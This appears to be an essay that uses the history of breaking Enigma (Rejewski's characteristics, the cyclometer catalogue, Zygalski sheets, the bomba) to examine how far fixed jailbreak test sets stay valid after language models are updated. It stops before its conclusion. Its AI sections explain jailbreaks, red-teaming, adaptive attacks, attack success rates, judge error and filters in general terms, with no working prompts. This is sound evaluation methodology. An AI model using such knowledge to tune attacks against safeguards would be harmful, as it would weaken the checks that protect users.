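# Why the Zygalski sheets stopped working in May 1940, and what that implies for fixed jailbreak test sets

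## Enigma keys and jailbreak test sets: the background

The Zygalski sheets were a catalogue on perforated paper that Polish and British codebreakers used to find the daily settings of the German Enigma cipher machine. The codebreakers completed the sheets in January 1940, after more than a year of work. About four months later, the German army and air force changed one step in their procedure for sending messages, which made the sheets useless.

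People who test AI models keep catalogues too. Theirs contain prompts meant to make a language model misbehave, and they run the same prompts against one model after another. If few of the old prompts work on a new version, the model may have become harder to attack in general, or only with those prompts. What does a stored collection still measure after developers update the models it was tuned to, and for how long?

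### The Enigma machine

Enigma looked like a portable typewriter with a panel of 26 small lamps in place of the paper. When the operator pressed a letter key, one lamp lit up to show the cipher letter. Marian Rejewski, the Polish mathematician who worked out the wiring of the military machine in the winter of 1932–33, describes the parts in his memoir *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, which appeared in English in 1981.

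The current ran from key to lamp through a plugboard, three wheels and a reflector. Each wheel was a disc with 26 electrical contacts on each face and irregular wiring inside, so a current entering at one letter generally left at another. The right-hand wheel turned one twenty-sixth of a revolution at every keystroke. Once per revolution it moved the middle wheel forward one place, and the middle wheel, much more rarely, moved the left-hand one. Pressing the same key twice in a row therefore usually lit two different lamps.

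The reflector sat at the left end and did not turn. Its wires joined its 26 contacts in pairs, which sent the current back through the wheels by a different route. The Germans added the plugboard, at the front of the machine, to the commercial model. A cable between two sockets swapped two letters, both when the current entered and when it left. Letters without a cable passed through unchanged.

Because the current could run along the same path in either direction, Enigma swapped letters in pairs. If A lit T at some position of the wheels, then T lit A at that position, and no letter could light itself. Casselman's *The Polish Attack on Enigma II* describes this as 13 transpositions, meaning that at any given moment Enigma divides the alphabet into 13 pairs and exchanges the two letters of each pair. (There are 26!/(2¹³ · 13!) = 7,905,853,580,625 ways to pair off 26 letters; Rejewski uses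 the same formula to count the possible reflectors.) At the next keystroke the wheels move and the pairs change. The swapping was convenient for the Germans because a receiver with the same set-up could type in the cipher text and read off the plain text, with no separate setting for deciphering.

One further part matters a good deal for the sheets. Each wheel carried a ring with the 26 letters on it, and the operator saw one letter of each ring through a small window. The ring could turn relative to the wiring inside it. The letter in the window therefore did not reveal how the wiring stood. Casselman puts the relation as an equation:

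$$\text{wheel position} = \text{window position} + \text{ring shift} \pmod{26}$$

If A is 0, a wheel that shows X (23) with a ring shift of 5 has its wiring at position 23 + 5 − 26 = 2. Someone who knows the window letter but not the shift still has 26 possible wiring positions to consider for that wheel.

### Daily keys, message keys and indicators

Every Enigma belonged to a network, and all the machines on a network needed the same set-up each day. This set-up, called the daily key, consisted of the wheel order (which wheels are in the machine and in what sequence), the ring settings and the plugboard connections. Units received a month of daily keys on a printed sheet. Rijmenants (2010) reports in *Enigma Message Procedures Used by the Heer, Luftwaffe and Kriegsmarine* that the sheets listed the days in reverse order, so that an officer could cut the current day off the bottom and hand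 the strip to the radio operator. Rijmenants adds on the Cipher Machines and Cryptology web page *Enigma Message Procedures* that the officer could lock the front panel after setting up the machine, leaving the operator able only to turn the wheels.

The number of possible daily keys was enormous, though the parts contributed very unequally. Three wheels have 26³ = 17,576 positions and fit into the machine in 6 orders, which makes 105,456 combinations. From December 1938 operators had five wheels to choose three from, hence 60 orders and 1,054,560 combinations. The plugboard dwarfs this. With six cables there are

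$$\frac{26!}{14!\;6!\;2^6} = 100{,}391{,}791{,}500$$

ways to plug it, and with ten cables about 151 trillion. The sources disagree on when the number of cables rose. Crypto Cellar's *Enigma Timeline* has a single jump from six to ten on 1 January 1939; Rejewski, who was reading the traffic at the time, reports five to eight from October 1936 and seven to ten from January 1939, and is probably the better guide.

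A daily key alone was not enough to keep messages secure. If every message on a network had begun with the wheels in the same position, the first letters of all the day's messages would have gone through one fixed set of swaps, the second letters through another, and so on. Each set of swaps is a simple letter-for-letter substitution, which a codebreaker with enough messages can solve. Rejewski mentions that the Poles, by then working in France, solved a Swiss machine of the Enigma type this way in 1940.

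German operators therefore chose a new wheel position for each message. The three letters giving this position were the message key. The receiver had the daily key from the printed sheet but had to learn the message key from the message itself. To avoid sending the message key openly, the operator enciphered it on the Enigma with the wheels at another position, called the starting position. The operator typed it twice because radio reception was often poor.

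The six letters that came out are the indicator. Its letters 1 and 4 hide the same letter of the message key, as do letters 2 and 5, and letters 3 and 6. An eavesdropper did not know what the hidden letter was, but did know that it was the same one both times. (Readers who go on to the sources will meet other names. Welchman (1986), in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, calls the message key the "text setting" and the starting position the "indicator setting"; the German word for the latter is *Grundstellung*. Gordon Welchman built up Hut 6, the section at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, that attacked army and air force Enigma.)

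Link (2009), in *Resurrecting Bomba Kryptologiczna*, reprints a real message that shows how the routine worked. General Walther von Brauchitsch sent it to an army group command in Frankfurt on 21 September 1938. The operator turned the wheels until the windows showed FRX, typed a three-letter message key twice and got HCALNU. He then turned the wheels to the message key and typed the text. The transmission consisted of FRX, unenciphered, then HCALNU, then the cipher text. The receiver set his wheels to FRX and typed HCALNU. If there were no transmission errors, the message key came up twice, and he set his wheels to it to decipher the rest. The message had three parts, each with its own indicator, and the operator used FRX for all of them.

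FRX was sent in clear, but without the ring settings nobody could tell from those window letters how the rotor wiring was positioned.

Army and air force operators followed three procedures in turn:

| Period | Starting position | Message key | Letters sent ahead of the text (example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 15 September 1938 | Part of the day's printed settings, the same for the whole network | Typed twice | XMC FZQ |
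| 15 September 1938 to May 1940 | Chosen by the operator and sent in clear | Typed twice | FRX HCALNU |
| From May 1940 | Chosen by the operator and sent in clear | Typed once | SCA ZHR |

XMC FZQ is an invented example from Rijmenants, and SCA ZHR comes from a test message that Crypto Cellar gives for the 1940 procedure. The 1938 change removed the starting position shared by a whole network, and the 1940 change removed the repetition, which the sheets relied on.

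The sources disagree about the dates. Rijmenants's article treats the two changes as one and says operators chose their own starting positions only from May 1940. That cannot be right, because Brauchitsch's operator was already sending one in clear in September 1938. Crypto Cellar dates the later change to 1 May 1940, but Welchman, who was there, remembered it as coming soon after the invasion of France, which began on 10 May. *The History of Hut 6*, the section's official history, lists a "change of indicating system" in the spring of 1940, a few months after the first break of a wartime key. Not every network changed at the same time. The network of the SD, the Nazi party's security service, kept the shared starting position until 1 July 1939, and the navy's main networks had a different system.

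### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or committing fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find its weaknesses, ideally before anyone else does. Much red-teaming of language models consists of trying to jailbreak them, but red teams also look for other failures, such as an AI agent leaking private data.

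A fixed test set is a stored list of prompts that testers run unchanged against every model. A program sends each prompt to the model and saves the reply, and a judge marks the reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. Some sets contain only plain harmful requests, which test whether a model refuses when nobody is trying to trick it. Others contain finished jailbreaks, and these sets most resemble a codebreaker's catalogue because someone found the jailbreaks in advance.

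In an adaptive attack, by contrast, the attacker (a person, a program or another language model) uses the model's reply to each failed prompt to revise it, and tries again until a prompt works or the budget runs out. Two models under adaptive attack will generally face different prompts, and the result depends on the attacker's skill and patience as well as on the model.

Both kinds of test usually report an attack success rate:

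$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{attempts}}$$

The formula is simple, but testers have to choose what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. An attempt can be a single run or a prompt that is run several times. If a tester runs 100 prompts ten times each and gets 50 successes, every one on a different prompt, the success rate per run is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 per cent. The rate per prompt is 50 per cent if a prompt counts as successful when any of its ten runs succeeds. Both figures are correct, so anyone comparing two published rates has to know whether each was counted per run or per prompt.

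The number of successes recorded depends on the judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model. A simple rule might look for stock phrases of refusal and count every reply without one as a success, even if the reply is confused or useless. Such errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge counts all 20 but also wrongly counts 3 per cent of the other 980. That adds about 29 false successes and raises the measured success rate from 2 per cent to 4.9 per cent. A change of judge between two rounds of testing can therefore look like a change in the model.

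Chance also affects the results, because models usually generate their replies partly at random, so a prompt that fails now may succeed a minute later. If each of 200 attempts had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the measured rate would typically differ from 10 per cent by about two percentage points, from the formula √(p(1 − p)/n). A drop from 10 to 8 per cent after an update would therefore be little evidence that the update had made a difference.

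### What an update can change

A developer can update a model by changing its weights, rewriting its system instructions, or adding or adjusting filters around it. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it responds. They change when a new model replaces an old one, or when the developer trains an existing model further, perhaps on examples of jailbreaks that used to work. The system instructions are text that the model receives before the user's input, and the developer can rewrite them without changing the weights. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen the user's input or the model's output and block what looks dangerous. A filter can stop a jailbreak that would still work on the model alone.

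A tester who sends prompts to a hosted service is normally testing the model, its instructions and its filters together, under a single product name, and often cannot tell which of them stopped a given prompt. If the developer has published the model's weights, the tester can keep an unchanged copy for years and vary the instructions and filters around it.

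## Enigma attacks and procedure changes, 1932 to September 1938

The Germans also updated Enigma several times. One update spoiled a card catalogue that had taken over a year to make. A later update defeated every method the Poles had for army and air force traffic, shortly before the Polish codebreaker Henryk Zygalski thought of the perforated sheets in autumn 1938.

Polish listening stations picked up the first military Enigma messages in July 1928. The Cipher Bureau in Warsaw tried to read them but gave up. In autumn 1932 the Bureau assigned Rejewski to resume the work alone, and gave him a commercial Enigma and several dozen intercepted messages a day.

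### Characteristics

At that time every operator on a network enciphered message keys at the same starting position, so the wheels passed through the same six positions at the start of every message that day. At each position Enigma swapped the letters in 13 pairs, and Rejewski called the six sets of swaps A, B, C, D, E and F. He did not know the swaps, but he knew that operators typed each message key twice, so A and D had acted on the same letter.

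If an indicator had d in first place and v in fourth, the operator had typed some letter x, which A turned into d. Since A only swaps letters, it also turns d back into x. Three keystrokes later, D turned x into v. Applying A and then D therefore takes d to v, whatever x was, so every other indicator that day beginning with d must also have v in fourth place. Rejewski could read the combined permutation, AD, directly from the intercepts.

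Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives three indicators from one day:

- dmq vbn
- von puy
- puc fmq

Letters 1 and 4 take d to v, v to p and p to f, which makes the chain d v p f. In the same way letters 2 and 5 give o u m b, and letters 3 and 6 give c q n y. (Welchman prints the last indicator as puc fmg. That must be a slip, because the completed permutation takes c to q.) More indicators lengthen a chain until it comes back to its first letter and closes into a cycle. The whole day looked like this:

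$$
\begin{aligned}
AD &= (dvpfkxgzyo)(eijmunqlht)(bc)(rw)(a)(s)\\
BE &= (blfqveoum)(hjpswizrn)(axt)(cgy)(d)(k)\\
CF &= (abviktjgfcqny)(duzrehlxwpsmo)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each letter goes to the next one in its bracket, and the last goes to the first. Rejewski called these three permutations the characteristics of the day.

He put the number of messages needed at about 60 in his memoir and about 80 in the 1980 paper. Both figures are plausible. If operators had chosen their letters at random, 80 indicators would leave about one letter of the alphabet unseen in each position, and a codebreaker could fill that gap by elimination. Sixty would leave two or three unseen, and knowing that the cycles always come in pairs of equal length would help fill those gaps.

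Casselman (2009), in *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma*, explains the pairing with a drawing. Pink lines join the letters that A swaps, and blue lines join the letters that D swaps. Every letter has one line of each colour, so the lines form closed loops in which the colours alternate. Each application of AD follows a pink line and then a blue one, so repeating it visits every second letter of the loop. Starting from a skipped letter, AD goes round the loop in the opposite direction and visits the rest. In Casselman's example with eight letters, the loop a–h–g–f–b–c–e–d gives the cycles (a g b e) and (h d c f). If A and D share a swap, those two letters form their own loop and give two cycles of one letter each, like (a) and (s) above.

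The pairing let Rejewski work back to the message keys. Two letters that A swaps always lie in different cycles of the same length. On the day above, a and s form the only one-letter cycles of AD, so A must swap a with s. Rejewski guessed that some operators would be lazy enough to choose aaa as a message key. Its indicator would have to begin with s, and he had three candidates:

- sug smf does not fit, because u is in a nine-letter cycle of BE and a is in a three-letter one.
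- sjm spo does not fit either, because j is also in a nine-letter cycle.
- syx scw fits in all three places.

Once Rejewski assumed that syx scw stood for aaa, a great many other indicators decoded to bbb, ccc and the like, which would hardly happen by chance. The Germans later forbade keys of three identical letters. Operators then began to avoid repeating even one letter, and Rejewski found this habit just as useful.

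Rejewski now had the six permutations A to F, which gave him six equations in which the wiring and the plugboard were the unknowns. In December 1932 French intelligence supplied the German daily keys for September and October, which included the plugboard connections. According to Copeland, in *Enigma*, the source was Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher branch. Rejewski still could not find the wiring until he guessed that the wires from the plugboard entered the wheels in alphabetical order, not in keyboard order as on the commercial machine. He was also lucky that the two months fell in different quarters of the year. The Germans then changed the wheel order every quarter, so each month had a different wheel on the right, where his method could work out its wiring.

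### The grill method and the extra cables of 1936

Even after they knew the wiring, the Poles had to find a new key every day. From early 1933 Rejewski did this with what Welchman calls the grill method. It depended on the plugboard leaving some letters unchanged, and six cables swap 12 letters and leave 14 as they were.

Rejewski began by ignoring the plugboard cables. For each of the 26 positions of the right-hand wheel, he could then calculate, from each of A to F, the substitution made by the other two wheels and the reflector. Those two wheels normally stand still during the first six keystrokes, so without cables the six results would agree exactly at the true position and disagree elsewhere. With six cables they agreed only in part, and he looked for this partial agreement by sliding a sheet with six slits over a table of the wheel's connections. When he found it, he had both the position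 of the right-hand wheel and the plugboard connections. The work was tiring, and the partial agreement was easy to miss.

For the other two wheels he at first tried all 26² = 676 positions by hand. The Poles could find the ring settings because many messages began with the German word *an* ("to") and an X for the space. They took a suitable message and turned the wheels until its first letters came out as ANX, which in the worst case meant trying all 17,576 positions.

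Two colleagues, Zygalski and Jerzy Różycki, joined Rejewski in 1933. Różycki found a way to tell which wheel was on the right. The wheels moved their left-hand neighbours at different letters: wheel I between Q and R, wheel II between E and F, and wheel III between V and W. He took two long messages whose message keys were close together and wrote one under the other. The correct alignment depended on where the neighbour had moved, and so on which wheel was on the right. In that alignment, about two columns in every 26 held the same letter twice, compared with about one in a wrong alignment, because some letters are much more common than others in German. Rejewski notes that this "clock method" was their only method that used the statistics of the language.

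These methods worked for three years, while the Germans changed very little. In October 1936, the Germans went from always using six cables to using between five and eight. Eight cables leave only ten letters unswapped, so the partial agreement Rejewski was looking for became weaker. That autumn the Germans also began to change the wheel order every day. There were more daily keys to find, because the air force had set up its own network in August 1935 and other organisations followed. The Poles needed a faster method that did not depend on the number of cables.

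### The cyclometer and its catalogue

They found it in the characteristics. The plugboard changes which letters stand in a cycle but cannot change how long the cycle is.

To see why, call the plugboard's swaps S, and let A₀ and D₀ be what the wheels and reflector would do without it. The current passes through the plugboard both ways, so A = S A₀ S and D = S D₀ S. Put together:

$$AD = S A_0 S \cdot S D_0 S = S\,(A_0 D_0)\,S$$

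The two S's in the middle cancel, because swapping the same letters twice changes nothing. The outer two only rename letters. If A₀D₀ contained the cycle (d v p f) and a cable joined v to m, AD would contain (d m p f), which still has four letters. Mathematicians call this operation conjugation, and it preserves cycle lengths for any permutations. In an afterword to Rejewski's memoir, the mathematician Cipher Deavours suggested teaching this fact to students as "the theorem that won World War II."

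A codebreaker who looked only at cycle lengths could therefore ignore the 100 billion ways of plugging six cables, and any larger number for seven or eight. That left 105,456 combinations of wheel order and wheel position, few enough to write on cards. Rejewski designed a device called the cyclometer to measure the cycle lengths for each card. It contained two sets of Enigma wheels, with the right-hand wheel of one set three steps ahead of its counterpart in the other, just as D comes three keystrokes after A. The two sets had 26 lamps with switches between them. When the operator switched on the current at one letter, it ran back and forth through the two sets until it returned to where it had started, lighting every lamp on the way. The lit lamps showed the letters of one cycle and its partner, so 20 lit lamps meant two cycles of ten. The operator then switched on a lamp that was still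 dark, and went on until all 26 letters were accounted for. The device also needed a variable resistor, because a current strong enough to light 26 lamps would have blown the bulbs when only two were in the circuit.

The Poles did this for every position of every wheel order, alongside their daily work, and it took them more than a year. After that, they worked out the characteristics from the day's intercepts as before and looked up the cycle lengths. For the day above, these were 10, 10, 2, 2, 1, 1 for AD; 9, 9, 3, 3, 1, 1 for BE; and 13, 13 for CF. The card gave the wheel positions, and its box gave the wheel order. They could then set a replica Enigma to that position and compare its cycles with the day's, letter by letter, to work out the plugboard connections. Rejewski remembered the whole job taking 10 or 15 minutes, and Welchman gives 10 to 20.

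The cards assumed that the middle wheel stood still while the operator typed the six letters. Welchman points out that Rejewski never explained what the Poles did when it moved, but that at least one of AD, BE and CF would nearly always escape. (Only a move between the third and fourth keystrokes affects all three, which should happen on about one day in 26.)

The cycle lengths did not always identify a single setting. No copy of the catalogue seems to survive, so Kuhl (2007), in *Rejewski's Catalog*, recreated it with a program. The 105,456 settings produced 21,230 different patterns of cycle lengths, of which 11,466 belonged to a single setting. About 92 per cent of the patterns fitted ten settings or fewer. Kuhl concludes that on most days the catalogue would have identified the setting or left a handful of candidates.

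That estimate seems too generous. The Germans picked a setting each day, so a pattern shared by many settings was more likely to come up than a rare one. By Kuhl's own counts, only 11 per cent of settings have a pattern to themselves, and about 39 per cent have a pattern shared by ten or fewer. On a typical day the Poles would have had more than ten cards to try. The worst case, with two 13-letter cycles in each of the three permutations, left 1,771 cards and would have come up about six times a year on each network. Most wrong cards probably failed at the plugboard stage, since no set of swaps would turn their cycles into the day's. Even so, 10 to 20 minutes was perhaps the time for a good day.

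### A new reflector, then a new procedure

On 2 November 1937, just when the cards were ready, the Germans replaced the reflector. (Rejewski's 1980 paper gives 1 November.) The current passed through the reflector at every keystroke, so the cycle lengths on the cards were wrong. The Poles had to work out the new reflector's wiring and then measure all 105,456 settings again. With practice, this took somewhat less than a year.

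They kept reading messages in the meantime. Early in 1938 the head of Polish intelligence ordered a two-week count, which found that the Bureau was deciphering about 75 per cent of the Enigma messages it intercepted. Rejewski thought that a few more staff could have raised this to 90 per cent. The second catalogue was still unfinished, so the Bureau must have deciphered many of these messages by the older, slower methods.

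The second catalogue cannot have had a long working life, because army and air force operators stopped sharing a starting position on 15 September 1938. Before then, 60 indicators intercepted in a day had supplied 60 links in the same three permutations, which the Poles could chain into cycles. After the change, they could still intercept 60 indicators in a day, but each came from a different set of six wheel positions, so its links could not be chained to those from any other. The Poles therefore had no cycles to look up in the catalogue and no permutations A to F to use with the grill. Rejewski's way of recovering message keys had also needed the shared starting position.

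But operators still typed the message key twice. Within a week or two the Poles had two new ideas that relied only on this repetition, and one of them was Zygalski's sheets.

### Stations that kept the old procedure

A change of procedure works fully only if everyone makes it, and twice the Poles profited because someone had not.

The navy had dropped the ordinary indicators on 1 May 1937. Its operators now took three letters from a book and disguised them with a table that replaced letters two at a time. The Poles' methods suddenly failed, and they did not know why. Sale writes in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* that a torpedo boat with the call sign AFA helped them. The boat had not received its instructions for the new system, so the navy told it, in another cipher that the Poles could read, to keep using the old one.

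Two or three messages from AFA were enough to find the starting position for 8 May. The Poles used a crib, a correct guess at part of a message's plain text. Continuation messages began with FORT, from the German for "continuation", and the time of the earlier message. Operators wrote digits using the top row of the keyboard, with Q for 1, W for 2 and so on, and put Y around them. A continuation of the 23.30 message therefore began FORTYWEEPYYWEEPY, with the time given twice. The starting position for 8 May was the same as for 30 April, and from there the Poles solved the days in between, at about 15 messages a day.

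This did not reveal the new indicator system to them. They suspected a two-letter substitution but got no further. Sale reports that in late 1939 Alan Turing, working on naval Enigma at Bletchley Park, deduced the complete system from the hundred or so solved messages.

The Nazi party's SD, whose network appeared in September 1937, made a more useful mistake. At first the Poles could not find the network's ring settings, because no message seemed to begin with ANX. The SD was putting its texts into a four-letter code before enciphering them. One message contained the ordinary word *ein* among the code groups, apparently because the codebook had no entry for it. The Poles used this word to find the ring settings, and then solved the code as well.

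The SD kept its old procedure when the army and air force changed theirs in September 1938. Three months later the Germans issued two additional wheels, IV and V, to every network, including the SD's. The Poles did not know how the new wheels were wired. They could no longer get characteristics from the army and air force indicators, but they still could from the SD's.

The Poles looked for a day on which one of the three old wheels stood on the right in the SD's machines. They could then use the grill to find that wheel's position and the plugboard connections. They assumed that one of the two remaining wheels was old and the other new, and solved for the new one much as Rejewski had solved for the third wheel in 1932. Wheels IV and V had the same wiring in army and air force machines, so the wiring recovered from SD traffic applied to those machines too. Welchman did not know this story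 when he wrote his book about Hut 6. He found it so hard to believe that anyone could recover the wiring by analysis that he supposed the Poles had secretly obtained the wheels.

The Poles went on reading the SD's messages, though not every day, because the extra plugboard cables introduced in January 1939 sometimes made the grill fail. On 1 July 1939 the SD adopted the new indicators, and the grill stopped working on SD messages too.

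## How the Zygalski sheets found the daily key, 1938 to April 1940

From September 1938, every army and air force message began with nine letters that a codebreaker could use: the three of the starting position, in clear, and the six of the indicator. Welchman (1982), in *The Hut Six Story*, gives the example KIE SPE SNT. The operator had set the windows to KIE and typed a message key twice, and S came up in both the first and the fourth place. The codebreakers called an indicator with such a repeat a female. The repeat could also fall in places 2 and 5 or in places 3 and 6. (Link reports that the name comes from the Polish *samiczki*, "little females", a play on *te same*, "the same". Welchman thought it came from the socket that takes a plug.)

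### What one female rules out

The machine turned the unknown first letter of the message key, x, into S at both the first and fourth keystrokes. Enigma swaps letters in pairs, so x and S were partners at both steps. At many wheel positions, none of the 13 pairs at step 1 recurs among the 13 at step 4, so no message key can produce a repeat in places 1 and 4. A female therefore rules out those positions.

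We can estimate how many positions that excludes by treating the two sets of pairs as random. Each letter is then equally likely to be paired with any of the other 25 at step 4, so each of the 13 pairs at step 1 has a 1 in 25 chance of recurring. On average, the two sets share 13/25 = 0.52 pairs.

Welchman worked this out for himself in October 1939. He took 0.52 for the chance that the two sets share a pair, and concluded that each female ruled out about half the positions. (He admits in the book that probability was never one of his strong points.) But 0.52 is an average, and some positions share two or three pairs, so the proportion that share at least one must be smaller. When many unlikely and nearly independent things could each happen, and 0.52 of them happen on average, the chance that none does is about $e^{-0.52}$. Hence:

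$$P(\text{at least one shared pair}) \approx 1 - e^{-0.52} \approx 0.405$$

An exact count over all possible pairings also gives 40.5 per cent. For the real machine, Rejewski reports in his 1980 paper that about 40 per cent of the positions in the Polish catalogue allowed a female. So one female ruled out about 60 per cent of the candidates, rather more than Welchman supposed.

The plugboard does not affect this, because a shared pair is two cycles of one letter each, and cables do not change the length of a cycle. A codebreaker could therefore test KIE SPE SNT against the wheels alone, without knowing how many cables the Germans were using. Which letter repeated did not matter at this stage either.

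### How the sheets worked

The codebreakers still didn't know the ring settings, so they couldn't tell the wheels' actual positions from the window letters K, I and E. But the whole network used the same ring settings that day, so they could tell how far apart different operators' starting positions were. If one operator started with K in the left-hand window and another with L, the second operator's left-hand wheel stood one place further on, whatever the ring setting.

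The Poles first considered tapes. One long tape would have a hole for every wheel position that allowed a female. Another would have holes for the day's females, at their known distances from one another. The codebreaker would slide the second tape along the first until every hole in it lay over a hole in the first. Rejewski writes that this was technically too difficult for them at the time. Zygalski solved the problem by laying the catalogue out in two dimensions, on sheets of thick paper.

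Each sheet represented one position of the left-hand wheel, so a series of 26 sheets covered one wheel order. Zygalski ruled a grid on each sheet, with the positions of the middle wheel along one side and the right-hand wheel along the other. A hole in a square meant that a female could occur in places 1 and 4 when the wheels started from that position. There were only 26 × 26 = 676 positions to record, but the sheets had to slide over one another without running out of squares, so Zygalski wrote the alphabet from A to Z and then again from A to Y in both directions. That made 51 × 51 = 2,601 squares, in which most positions appeared four times. With holes in 40 per cent of the squares, a sheet needed about 1,040 holes, close to the thousand or so that Rejewski recalls in his memoir.

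To use the sheets, a codebreaker needed a table with a lamp under a window 26 squares wide and 26 high. The codebreaker worked out which sheets to use and where to lay them from the rule that the wheel position is the letter in the Enigma's window plus the ring setting.

Suppose the codebreaker is testing one wheel order and guesses that the left-hand ring setting is 1. For KIE, the left-hand wheel would have been at K + 1 = L, so the codebreaker takes sheet L, which can be used to test all 676 combinations of the middle and right-hand ring settings at once. The codebreaker lays it with the square for I and E in one corner of the window. The square three columns and five rows from that corner is for I + 3 and E + 5, where the two wheels would have stood if their ring settings were 3 and 5. Each square in the window therefore represents one pair of ring settings, and it represents the same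 pair on every sheet the codebreaker adds by the same rule.

Here is how five females from Welchman's book would be laid out:

| Female | Places of the repeat | Sheet, if the left-hand ring setting is 1 | Square in the corner of the window (middle, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIE SPE SNT | 1 and 4 | L | I, E |
| LTS VBY QGY | 3 and 6 | M | T, U |
| EGP OHA OCM | 1 and 4 | F | G, P |
| RYM XWN PWV | 2 and 5 | S | Y, N |
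| XXY ZDF JDA | 2 and 5 | Y | X, Z |

The right-hand letter moves on by one for a repeat in places 2 and 5, and by two for a repeat in places 3 and 6. Casselman points out that steps 2 and 5 from M are the same as steps 1 and 4 from N, so one kind of sheet works for all the females. Welchman missed this in his own design, which had separate sheets for each pair of places and would have tripled the number to make.

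Light came through the stack only where every sheet had a hole, which marked the ring settings that allowed all the females. If the stack went dark, the guess about the left-hand ring was wrong for that wheel order. The codebreaker then cleared the table and tried ring setting 2, with sheets M, N, G, T and Z in the same places. Ruling out a wrong guess seldom took all the day's females. Seven sheets leave on average about one lit square out of 676, so most wrong stacks would have gone dark by the eighth or ninth sheet.

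There were 26 guesses for each of the six wheel orders, making 156 stacks in all. Sale notes in *The Zygalski Sheets* that a codebreaker would, on average, find the answer halfway through.

A sheet did not apply to a female if the middle wheel moved between the two encipherments of the repeated letter. The notches that moved the middle wheel were on the rings, so the codebreaker could tell from the window letters when this would happen. Welchman says that such females could be discarded. For any given right-hand wheel, this would have removed about 3 females in every 26.

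### From the lit square to the plugboard

When light came through, the codebreaker could read off most of the daily key. The series in use gave the wheel order, the choice of sheets gave the left-hand ring setting, and the position of the lit square gave the other two ring settings. With the cyclometer cards, the Poles had to find the ring settings separately, by looking for messages that began with ANX. That step was no longer necessary because German operators now sent the starting position in clear, which supplied the window letters.

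The plugboard connections were still missing. Sale describes how to get them from the females. The codebreaker sets up an Enigma with the wheel order and ring settings just found, but without cables, and turns the windows to KIE. The codebreaker then looks for a letter that lights the same lamp at the first and fourth keystrokes. Suppose G lights M both times. The shared pair in the wheels is then G and M, and one of those letters came out as S in the message. So a cable joined S to G or to M. If S had been one of the pair, it could instead have had no cable.

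Ordinary indicators helped too. Link shows this with Brauchitsch's message of September 1938, which began FRX HCALNU. Deciphered without cables, HCALNU becomes AGUMGI. The message key was typed twice, so the two halves should match, but only the G does. For the first and fourth letters to agree, a cable must join either H to U or L to B. Link listed such alternatives for a dozen indicators, plugged in a cable that appeared twice, and repeated these steps until the two halves of every deciphered indicator matched. Only three of the indicators were authentic. Link generated the others from the known key because the day's other traffic has not survived. Brauchitsch's operator had chosen AGI as the first message key. The message ordered German troops to hold the western fortifications at all costs if the French attacked.

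### How many females were enough

Each female leaves about 40 per cent of the wrong candidates standing, so n females leave

$$\text{chance survivors} \approx \text{candidates} \times 0.4^{\,n}$$

A candidate here is a wheel order together with three ring settings. There were 105,456 of them with three wheels to choose from, and 1,054,560 with five. The correct candidate always survives if the females are genuine, so it comes on top of the numbers in this table:

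| Females | Messages needed | Chance survivors, 6 wheel orders | Chance survivors, 60 wheel orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 1,080 | 10,799 |
| 10 | 83 | 11 | 111 |
| 12 | 100 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 15 | 125 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 150 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Another of Welchman's calculations, this one correct, gives the number of messages. Whatever letter x became at step 1, it had a 1 in 25 chance of becoming the same letter at step 4. The chance is the same for the other two pairs of places, so a message yields 3/25 = 0.12 females on average, or about one in every eight messages.

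In his memoir, Rejewski illustrates the method with ten females and says that one hole would probably remain. That seems optimistic, because with six wheel orders, ten females would leave about 11 false holes as well as the true one. Welchman, by contrast, overestimated the number left, because he assumed that each female removed only half the candidates. He expected 12 females to leave about 250 out of a million, but the number is closer to 18. He thought even 250 would be manageable, since experts could check each one by trying to work out a consistent plugboard.

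In practice the yield was probably somewhat worse than in the table. Losing one female to a movement of the middle wheel multiplies the number of false candidates left by 2.5. Operators who used one starting position for several messages, as Brauchitsch's did with FRX, also reduced the yield, because two females of the same kind at FRX require the same sheet in the same place. The number of females also varied by chance, and a hundred messages might easily contain only nine, which would leave over 270 false candidates among the million.

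False females were more dangerous than a shortage of females. A misheard Morse letter, or a message from another network that got into the pile, could create a false female, which had about a 60 per cent chance of covering the correct square. The search would then fail, however many good females there were. Welchman worried about this because many signals were weak and pairs of letters such as L and V were easy to confuse.

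### The bomba

Rejewski's own idea, from the same week or two in autumn 1938, was a machine that needed far fewer females. It worked only if the repeated letter was the same in three of them, as in this example from his memoir:

- RTJ WAH WIK
- HPN RAW KTW
- DQY DWJ MWR

If no cable was attached to W, pressing W on an Enigma without cables, at the right wheel positions, had to light the same lamp twice, three keystrokes apart, for each of the three messages. A machine called the bomba searched for these positions. It contained three pairs of wheel sets. The two sets in each pair were offset by three steps, as in the cyclometer, and the pairs were set apart by the known distances between the starting positions. A motor turned all the wheels together through the 17,576 positions in about two hours, and the machine stopped wherever all three pairs gave a repeat. The AVA factory in Warsaw had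 built six of the machines by November 1938, one for each wheel order.

Link rebuilt the bomba in software and found that Rejewski's published accounts do not explain how to read the result. The ring settings came from how far the machine had turned from its start, not from the letters themselves at which it stopped.

Each female ruled out more candidates with the bomba than with the sheets. A sheet tested only whether some pair of letters recurred, which happens at 40 per cent of positions. The bomba tested whether the letter W kept its partner, which happens by chance at 1 position in 25. Three females therefore cut the bomba's candidates by a factor of 25³ = 15,625, and all six machines would have made about seven false stops in total. The sheets needed ten or eleven females to narrow the candidates as far.

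The bomba relied on the assumption that no cable was attached to W. If one was, the machine looked for the wrong letter and would find the true setting only by accident. With k cables, a given letter is free with probability (26 − 2k)/26. When the Poles designed the bomba, the Germans used five to eight cables, which gave a probability between 62 and 38 per cent. With ten cables, the maximum from January 1939, it was 23 per cent.

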